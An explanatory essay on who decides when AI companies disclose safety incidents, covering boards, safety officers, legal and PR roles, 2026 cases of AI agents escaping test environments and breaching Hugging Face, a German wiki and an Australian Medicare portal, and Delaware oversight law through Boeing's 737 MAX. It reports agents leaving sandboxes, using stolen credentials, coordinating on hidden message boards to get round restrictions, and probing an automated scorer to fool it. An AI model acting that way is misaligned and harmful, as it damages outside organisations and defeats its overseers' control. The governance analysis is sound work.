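# Who decides when an AI company discloses a safety incident: boards, safety officers and independence from public relations

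## What a disclosure decision is and who takes part in it

A disclosure decision is a company's choice about whether to tell outsiders that something has gone wrong, which outsiders to tell, when to tell them, and what to say. Airlines, carmakers, drug companies and operators of nuclear plants have made such decisions for decades, mostly under laws that fix part of the answer in advance. Companies that build large AI models are subject to fewer such laws and have less practice. These decisions became urgent for them in 2026, when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a series of actions) went beyond the limits their developers had set, in some cases on somebody else's computers. Much of the evidence about such an event is in the developer's own logs, so the public largely depends on the developer to hear of it, even though the developer has products to sell, investors to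 reassure and a reputation to protect.

Suppose that one Tuesday evening an engineer at an AI company notices in the logs of a training run that an agent is copying files to a server at a small university. The agent had no permission to leave its closed test environment. It had found a password that a student once left in a public code repository, and it was using the university's disk to keep notes. The engineer tells the on-call safety team, which stops the run, opens an investigation and informs the head of security. By Friday the investigators know that the agent logged in on eleven days and stored about three hundred files, but not whether it opened the student records on the same machine. The university hasn't noticed anything. Someone at the company now has to decide what to tell the university, the authorities and the public.

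OpenAI puts the steps in much the same order in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it complies with AI-safety rules in California and the European Union. Staff first assess whether an event qualifies as a safety incident, then how severe it is and which internal teams need to know. Response teams look for the cause, scope and impact. The company also analyses whether a law obliges it to report, and whether any other "external outreach is advisable". OpenAI does not say in the framework who makes that last judgement.

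The alert engineer is also realistic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of them.

### Four acts under one word

"Disclosing the incident" sounds like one act. It can be as many as four.

The engineer's message to the safety team is escalation, which means passing a concern up to someone inside the company with the authority to act on it. Nobody outside the company learns anything from it. Notification means telling someone directly. The company notifies the affected party if it then calls the university's IT department, and it notifies a regulator if it files a report with a government agency. Publication is a statement to everybody, such as a blog post.

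These acts require different amounts of certainty. The university can change its password on Tuesday night, so a two-line email that night is more useful to it than a thorough account in October. A regulator can take a provisional report in confidence and correct it later. Most readers of a blog post will read it only once, which is a fair reason to get it right before publishing. Publishing too early can also hurt the victim if the password still works when the post goes up.

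Security engineers have long kept private notice separate from publication. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. Under the policy, staff prefer to email the vendor's security address or file a private report on the code-hosting site GitHub, and by default they avoid public trackers. A security program manager coordinates the disclosures and keeps the records. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar approach for safety information in general, in which commercially sensitive details of development would go only to governments, while accounts of harms and near misses would also go to other developers and independent experts.

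A company that says nothing in public may still have acted well if it has told the people who needed to know. Problems arise when it treats all outside communication as one decision to "go public", because it then delays every notice until the slowest one is ready, and the university isn't told until the press release goes out.

OpenAI's newer procedure for misbehaving models carries some of this risk. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that may require telling a third party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. This procedure therefore gives the third party, the outsider with most at stake, no date by which to expect a warning, though other OpenAI procedures may well provide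 one sooner.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Whether the university case is an "incident" depends on which definition the company uses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines an incident broadly, as an event that either caused real-world harm (a harm event) or could have done so but did not (a near miss). A hazard is a condition of the system that makes incidents possible, such as the hole in the test environment through which the agent left. On Friday nobody knows whether the agent copied student records, which would be a harm event, or only kept its notes on the disk, which would be close to a near miss.

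Official definitions are mostly narrower, as a comparison by Sidhu and colleagues shows. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that lead to harm. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law SB 53 also mainly covers harmful events, but it includes cases where a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Both laws set deadlines, from 24 hours to 15 days, only for events that meet their definitions.

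The university case would probably fall outside both laws because no student records were opened. It would still be a misalignment incident, meaning an event in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, whether or not it breaches anyone's security. A manager would therefore answer no if asked whether this was a serious incident but yes if asked whether the model did something the company did not intend, so whoever chooses the question makes a good part of the disclosure decision.

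### What the participants want

Safety staff generally want the event written up and shared, because other people run similar models and could learn from it. They fear that it will happen again after a warning nobody acted on. Security staff are used to being more careful about what they share, because details of a weakness can help the next attacker. Wei and Heim distinguish safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the system from outsiders. An agent that logs in to a stranger's server is both a safety and a security problem, and the two teams may in good faith give opposite advice about it.

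Lawyers think about liability, because anything the company says about the university's server, or its engineers write to each other, may turn up in a lawsuit. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, which gives lawyers a reason to direct the investigation themselves and to discourage speculation in emails. This is ordinary, sensible advice for a client who may face a claim, but it also reduces what investigators write down and therefore what anyone could later publish.

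Reuters described a conflict along these lines in a report carried by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Four people familiar with the matter said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at what the company's agents had been doing, and that others, including legal advisers, resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false. Because the sources are unnamed and the company denies those claims, the report does not settle what happened. Fear of penalties is known to deter reporting, though, and Wei and Heim note that a voluntary reporting scheme fails if the people who should use it expect to be fined for reporting.

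Communications staff protect the company's reputation, so they care about timing and tone. They prefer one clear announcement that won't need correcting to several partial ones. They do not always favor keeping quiet. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI published a frank report in July 2026 about a misaligned internal model but kept it off its official account because it feared readers would see it as self-promoting hype. This account of OpenAI's motive is second-hand, but if it is right, concern about publicity affected how many people saw the report without preventing its publication.

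Investor relations staff, who speak to shareholders and lenders, want to avoid surprises and make sure all investors hear news at the same time. They fear a fall in the share price and the lawsuits that follow. Listed companies in the United States must maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting relevant facts to the people who approve public statements. A private company raising money has similar worries but fewer rules to follow.

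The chief executive receives all of this advice and can overrule any of the advisers. But the incident is about to disrupt the chief executive's own product launch, which makes it awkward for them to act as an impartial judge. Directors fear first learning of the event from a newspaper. They also fear a claim under Delaware law that they neglected their duty of oversight, which requires a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks.

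### Delay without bad faith

Nobody in the invented company needs to want a cover-up for the university to wait two months.

The investigators want to know more about the student records before anyone contacts the university, and another week might be enough. By the end of that week another question has come up, and waiting for the answer is just as reasonable as before. OpenAI plans to base its reports to authorities on its investigation and repair work, and to submit them within any legal deadline. Where the law sets no deadline, nothing in this process prevents the company from continuing to wait.

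Deciding what counts as an incident can delay disclosure for longer. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported. Both reasons are about classification. OpenAI had signed the European code of practice, but the code's deadlines do not apply to this kind of event, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. On the resemblance to earlier behaviour, Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem. The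 Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. That was true, but no standard prevented the company from disclosing the activity.

Dealing with another incident can also delay disclosure. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with another breach, in which the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Grouping cases together can cause delay too. On 16 September OpenAI announced a new procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In the passage quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report,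 or had added them to the documentation of a new model.

Outsiders cannot tell whether an executive who delays disclosure is overworked or evasive. This is a reason for having deadlines and named decision-makers, which work without proof of motive.

### What directors can know

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for overseeing a company. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect its members. Directors appoint the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approve the largest decisions, but they do not run the business from day to day. Many have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year. An independent director has no management job at the company and no significant business tie to it.

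Boards delegate some of their work, usually on audit and pay, to committees, which are small groups of directors with a written charter. A board safety committee oversees safety and has a right to reports on it. It can summon officers, ask for documents and, if its charter allows, hire its own advisers. It can decide only what the board has delegated to it, and it makes recommendations on everything else. Its members won't find the university's server in a log file themselves, so they will learn of it only if somebody tells them.

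That person is normally a manager. Management drafts the agenda and writes the papers, and each layer shortens the report from the layer below. An engineer's two pages might become a paragraph for the head of security, then half a line on a slide, such as "one containment issue, resolved". No one has lied, but a director who reads the slide has no reason to ask a question. In its framework, OpenAI promises to present material changes to that framework to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The framework describes no such step for individual incidents, although OpenAI's internal response plan may contain one.

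### Three meanings of independence

People who call for an "independent" disclosure decision may mean any of three arrangements, and a company can have one without the others.

ITPro reports that under OpenAI's September procedure, any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be published, and technical staff decide whether to publish it. This formally keeps the decision away from the press office, but the technical staff still work for the same chief executive, who sets their budgets.

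People who ask who decides on disclosure may mean who can edit the text. Suppose a company's safety team wins the argument for publishing and drafts the sentence, "Our agent used a stolen password to enter a university's server on eleven days." After review, it reads, "During testing, a model interacted with an external system." The company still publishes, but the sentence no longer mentions the stolen password, the university or the eleven days. A safety officer's right to publish is of little use if someone else has final say over the wording.

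The question of who decides may also be about who can go around management. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), employees can report a safety concern, anonymously if they wish, to a line that the Compliance team runs. Compliance consults experts and may then pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the SSC, "as appropriate". It may also conclude that the right people have already dealt with the matter. Concerns raised through this line can therefore reach the directors, but only if Compliance passes them on.

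Employees are freer to report to the authorities. OpenAI tells its staff that they may report to a regulator, a legislator or the police without telling the company first, and it forbids retaliation against those who do so in good faith. The same policy treats leaking to the media as misconduct. The engineer who found the university's server could lawfully call the California Attorney General's hotline, but she could lose her job for calling a newspaper.

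## How AI companies disclosed their agents' incidents in 2026

Some OpenAI employees talked to the New York Times in 2026, and DT Next carried the resulting report, which also drew on internal messages. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked another company, two employees emailed top executives because they feared that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

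The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw messages from the exchange, so there is little doubt that it took place, though the article does not name the executives who replied. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. In this case the warning did reach people with the authority to act on it, and they had a release date to meet. Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

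OpenAI's agents later caused more known incidents than any other company's. For three of these incidents, there is enough evidence to reconstruct who knew what and when, but it is harder to establish who made the decisions about disclosure.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test.

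According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages in a company file store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were exchanging messages in a similar way, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a crash, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the file store. They took the store offline that day and reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July.

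OpenAI wrote that at this point the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board. The team in May and the responders in June had both known about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these events among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI conceded that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

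The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected them, announced the break-in on 16 July and told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had accessed OpenAI's data. Another alarm went off inside OpenAI on 19 July. Responders following it up found Hugging Face passwords on 20 July among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They called Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

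OpenAI disclosed the incident about a day after learning of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives more weight to the week before, when the company did not know what its agents had done. A day is fast, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves when it has a real choice, because by 20 July the break-in was public, the police had received a complaint, and the victim held a clue that led to OpenAI. If the company had kept quiet, someone could still have followed that clue.

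OpenAI did not say who approved the call to Hugging Face or the public statement. It wrote that its response teams reported regularly to executive leadership and that outside lawyers, with experts hired to assist them, were key partners. OpenAI (2026) said in the public statement that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on its new controls, and it later added that the committee was overseeing the review. Neither role amounts to deciding what to publish. In August OpenAI listed "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents" among its planned repairs, including decisions about notifying affected parties. Presumably some of its staff had been unsure in July who could make these decisions.

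The July statement was worded with some care for appearances. Its title said that OpenAI and Hugging Face would "partner to address security incident", a friendly description given that one company's models had broken into the other's systems. The text below the title did state plainly that OpenAI's models were responsible.

The statement also contained mistakes. It called the main model involved a "pre-release model", but a week later OpenAI said it was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. The statement also said that the agents had been trying to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI had asked to study the event, reported in August that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Receiving an early account that was wrong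 about the motive did Hugging Face no harm. This matters because OpenAI later said that its slowest disclosure took so long because it wanted to get the facts right first.

According to Forlini, OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the models' reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. However, the 27 June decision to let the test run fell outside that week, as did every decision about whom to tell.

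### The German wiki

Between May and June, OpenAI agents doing timed web-research tasks took over an almost abandoned German wiki for programmers and used it to exchange answers and ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed them in June and began deleting pages, and the agents made backups. On 21 June, somebody on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki as a person would. The agents' edits stopped the next day.

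These dates come from researchers outside the company. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, worked with Cormac Slade Byrd and two colleagues to rebuild the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They counted roughly 18,000 agent posts on the wiki and other sites, and published on 4 September, the day Reuters ran its story.

OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later, 76 days after someone on its network first looked at the wiki. The June visit makes it likely that somebody at the company had found the problem by then, and perhaps had stopped it, but it does not prove that any executive knew at the time. Reuters' sources said only that officials had known for "weeks". OpenAI has done little to clarify the timing. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026), it did not immediately reply when Reuters asked what it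 had known and why it had waited.

"Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote, and it reported findings about misalignment in research publications such as system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and risks. It explained that the Hugging Face incident instead went through the ordinary process for security incidents because the agents had compromised the security of two companies.

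On this account, nobody had to decide to hide the wiki. A company responds to a security incident with a process that involves responders, executives and calls to victims, but it holds a research finding until the next suitable publication. Once someone had classified the wiki as research, no later step required anyone to ask whether to tell its moderator.

The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with Reuters' sources, who said that investigators who wanted a wider inquiry met resistance, some of it from legal advisers. Researchers normally want to look further into a research question. OpenAI's denial, as NDTV carried it, concerned only the legal team. The spokesperson added that the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on it. Neither statement contradicts the claim that officials knew for weeks. Nolan (2026) writes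 in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet. This claim deserves less weight because it does not appear in the Reuters story that NDTV carried.

Regulators and legislators may have heard different things from OpenAI. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived, so it could have come before or after the press found out. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. OpenAI had told the public on 28 July that its review had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident, which would have been true whether or not the company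 then knew about the wiki.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines. After failing to get the figures, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

This is the best documented of the three cases, because on 23 November an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, used them to build a timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. The team found it while searching billions of old training and test runs, in a review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face incident. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that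 runs Medicare.

The agency's security staff found the email about 36 hours later, in a daily review of the mailbox. They started checking it on Monday 14 September, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The responsible minister's advisers were told about the incident on 17 September, and the Prime Minister's office was told on 19 September.

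An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in 2026, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it 92 days later. OpenAI apparently did not notice the breach for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days before telling the agency. When the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, he complained that it took until 10 September "before there was any notification at all", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. The complaint was fair, but the government itself then took another nine days to inform his office.

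No outsider knew anything during the 29 days, so OpenAI was free to choose when to disclose. It told ITPro, for the article *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later gave an Australian parliamentary committee the same reason, saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. The short email OpenAI sent after the 29 days offered to brief the agency's security team and to supply evidence "as available", so the company still did not have a finished account after a month of checking.

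In early September, during this period, Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* that Kwon told the committee Altman hadn't known about it, although others at OpenAI had. If that is right, a security team had known for about three weeks that the company had broken into the Australian government's computers, and its chief executive still hadn't heard when he met Marles.

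Kwon's account also complicates the case for taking disclosure away from the press office. The security team recorded the breach and wrote the email, and there is no sign that a publicist or salesman delayed it. Technical staff seem to have handled the disclosure largely on their own, and they were still slow, because they wanted to be sure and faced no deadline or pressure from anyone senior.

### The mailbox

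OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws. Albanese called the manner of the notification unacceptable. OpenAI may simply have been following its policy for disclosing flaws in other organisations' software, under which it "generally" uses the recipient's own procedure for receiving such reports. The mailbox was part of Services Australia's procedure.

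This may explain the choice of address, but little else. The policy contains no instructions for cases in which OpenAI's agent has already used the flaw to get into someone's server. Even for ordinary flaws, it lets staff choose another route and, in certain circumstances, inform others, including government cybersecurity bodies. It also did not prevent anyone from telephoning after sending the email.

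The policy also does not explain the delay in the Australian case. It requires an engineer to validate each finding and a colleague to review it, which takes some time, but in July OpenAI had told the maker of its file-store software about a flaw the day after finding the damage. OpenAI was running that software and needed the fix, a reason to hurry that it did not have in the Australian case.

Kwon did not defend the choice. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* quotes him as saying that people had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact "the technical counterparties". One would expect people who report software flaws for a living to think this way, whether or not anyone looked up the policy.

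The choice of mailbox affected how the agency responded. Recipients queue a tip about a flaw and first check that the flaw exists. The wording of OpenAI's email also made it look like such a tip. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, the email opened by announcing "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity" and closed with "Best". Further down, the email said that an OpenAI model had read internal files and written a test file to the server. The agency's head of information security still first told his colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and the portal stayed online for more than five days after the email arrived. If OpenAI had phoned to say that its agent had been inside the server in June, the agency would probably have started by asking what the agent did there.

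OpenAI's official programme for reporting flaws has the same weakness. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the security nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, told The New York Times that his team reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through the programme in September. The report languished until he wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company.

### A victim that wanted silence

On 18 September a staffer in the office of the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, read that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and set itself deadlines for disclosing simple ones. The staffer emailed Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, to ask whether OpenAI would disclose the Medicare breach next. McDonald later texted the office that he would "seek agreement" that OpenAI publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement".

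His message shows what he meant to ask for, but not whether OpenAI agreed. He had good reasons for asking. His staff were still checking logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted, and other weak points in the same service still needed repair. The request also fitted OpenAI's policy on software flaws, under which the company usually waits for the software owner's consent before publishing.

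But Services Australia also had reason to be embarrassed. It had failed to notice an intruder in June, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have found out without OpenAI's email. The briefing prepared for the minister on 18 September described the breach as sensitive because of media interest in AI incidents. A victim in this position has its own press office and reasons to delay disclosure. If publication depends on its consent, the decision passes to another organisation with a reputation to protect.

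OpenAI has since adopted a milder version of this arrangement. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said on 15 October that organisations affected by its older incidents may choose whether OpenAI names them, and that if they decline, the company publishes a general account of what happened. This protects victims from unwanted attention without letting them keep the incident from being disclosed, provided the general account is detailed enough to be useful.

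### The apology and the new promise

Kwon appeared before the committee in Sydney on 6 October, after Altman declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he opened with an apology and said OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". By then the Australian cases had grown to include at least five federal and state government websites, and OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide that its agents had affected them in some way.

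Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify those affected even when it did not fully understand what had happened, and would work out the rest with them. The company had done so in one case a week earlier, when it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited this to new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in ways it shouldn't.

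Nine days later Lehane put the commitment differently. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, he said that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something", but he did not commit to a deadline. OpenAI spent 29 days becoming confident before it emailed Services Australia, and Lehane's wording would allow the same delay again. The two statements can be reconciled if "confident" means only that the company is sure something happened. Both men said that OpenAI would accept a legal duty to report. Lehane added that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to hear at once. A short first notice, with the analysis to follow, would satisfy both.

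On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, though it found no access to non-public information. The same day Transluce, an independent research lab, said that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a crude and unsuccessful hack of a Department of Education website, as reported in WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure*. OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's findings. OpenAI was by then searching some 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, yet Transluce, a small lab using data from the open web, still found activity that OpenAI had not announced.

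### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that the company had been investigating at length since that hack, and that a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no breach of an Australian government site.

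Meta followed in the first week of August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a report on the incident by the news site The Information. An outside contractor had set up a security test wrongly, which let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model get onto the internet. The model then broke into another company's systems and made changes there. Google has also revealed that its AI escaped a test environment and attacked outside computers, according to the New York Times report in DT Next, which gives no further details.

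The table lists these incidents alongside OpenAI's. "Not given" means the date is missing from the press accounts named above, though the company may have published it elsewhere. "Unknown" means OpenAI did not provide the date when it acknowledged the incident.

| Incident | Company discovered it | Company told those affected | Public learned of it | Did outsiders force the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
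| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alarm on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Largely. The victim had announced the break-in and held evidence pointing to OpenAI |
| OpenAI: German wiki, 24 May–22 June | Unknown. Someone on OpenAI's network visited the site from 21 June | Unknown | 4 September from Reuters, 5 September from OpenAI | Yes. Researchers found the posts and Reuters reported them |
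| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian Prime Minister | No for the notice to the agency. The government then made it public |
| Anthropic: three organisations, tests from April onward | Not given | Not given | 30 July | No outside discovery reported, but it came nine days after OpenAI's admission |
| Meta: one unnamed company | Not given | Not given | First week of August | Unclear. The Information reported it |
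| Google: outside computers | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Of its three incidents, OpenAI was quickest to disclose the one at Hugging Face, which had already gone public. It took 29 days to disclose the Medicare incident, which nobody outside knew about. Outside pressure could explain the difference, but so could severity, because Altman has called the Hugging Face incident the most severe event the company has seen, and people tend to deal with the worst problem first. Three cases are too few to show which explanation is right. OpenAI's admission may also have prompted Anthropic and Meta, which both came forward within about two weeks of it. They may have looked for incidents only after they saw what had happened to OpenAI, or they may have already known about their own and found it easier to disclose them once another company had done so. The dates on which they discovered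 their incidents would help to settle this.

Meta's case involves another participant in the decision, a security-testing contractor called Irregular, which gave its own public account. Irregular described the event as the same kind of configuration mistake that Anthropic had disclosed and insisted that it was not a "sandbox escape", the usual term for a model breaking out of its test environment. The distinction is real, because a model that uses access left open by mistake has shown less capability than one that breaks through a working barrier. However, Irregular was itself responsible for the configuration mistake.

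## Boeing and the 737 MAX: what a board must do to learn about safety

OpenAI says its security team knew about the Medicare breach for weeks before its chief executive did. It is still unclear when OpenAI's directors found out. Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, which holds directors to a duty of oversight. Delaware's courts have defined that duty through lawsuits over kickbacks, contaminated ice cream and crashed aircraft.

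Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the board had made almost no arrangements to be told about safety. The settlement committed Boeing to a board safety committee and regular safety reports. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and shareholders sued again, although the board had by then arranged to receive a great deal of safety information.

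### The duty of oversight

The duty is often called the Caremark duty, after a health care company whose staff had paid doctors for referring patients to it. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and lost about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 William Allen, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies, approved a settlement. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them the information they need, including whether it is obeying the law. He also thought the case against Caremark's directors was weak, and warned that such claims would be among the hardest in company law to win.

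Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit against the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any system of reporting and controls, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it, including the warnings it produces. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance programme that reported to them, even though it had failed.

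The court treated a breach as disloyalty to the company rather than carelessness. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

Shareholders bring these suits on behalf of the company, which receives any money they win. Normally the board decides whether the company should sue. To take that decision away from the board, shareholders must show that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter fairly, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves. They must show this before they can question any witnesses, so they rely largely on company records that Delaware law allows them to inspect. At this stage, the judge assumes that their specific allegations are true. The best-known oversight opinions therefore decide only whether a case may continue.

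For years, courts dismissed nearly all suits accusing directors of failing to oversee their companies. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived one against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems to the directors. Managers had received positive tests for listeria in the years before the outbreak, but the board's minutes did not mention them. The company replied that it had met its regulatory requirements and that managers had reported to the board on operations. Chief Justice Leo Strine found this inadequate. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food, so the directors had to make their own effort to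 monitor it.

In January 2023 another Chancery judge, Travis Laster, extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run a company from day to day. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, of ignoring sexual harassment at the company. Laster ruled that officers must try in good faith to gather information about their own area and report serious warnings upward. By this reasoning, a head of security who deliberately withheld news of a breach could be liable. About five weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had also received warnings but had responded to them.

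It remains very hard to hold directors liable. Zurn (2026) explained in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, is not enough. Directors are not liable if they honestly tried to run a reasonable system and tried to respond to what they learned from it, even if they did both badly. Morgan Zurn was the judge in both Boeing suits. She allowed the first to go ahead and dismissed the second.

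### What Boeing's directors did not hear

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019.

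Zurn's opinion of September 2021 describes a board much like Blue Bell's. No committee was responsible for overseeing airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. The full board set aside no regular time for safety, and when it discussed the 737 MAX, it talked mostly about production and competition with Airbus. Managers reported on safety when they saw fit, and nothing required them to pass on bad news. Employees' safety complaints went to managers, and Boeing had no protocol for bringing serious ones to the directors.

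The shareholders had a stronger claim about the months between the crashes. According to the opinion, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened. In mid-November the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software from airlines and pilots, and Muilenburg assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. The directors first discussed the crash on 23 November, 25 days after it happened, in an optional telephone call. In February, the month before the second crash, they decided to postpone any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished theirs.

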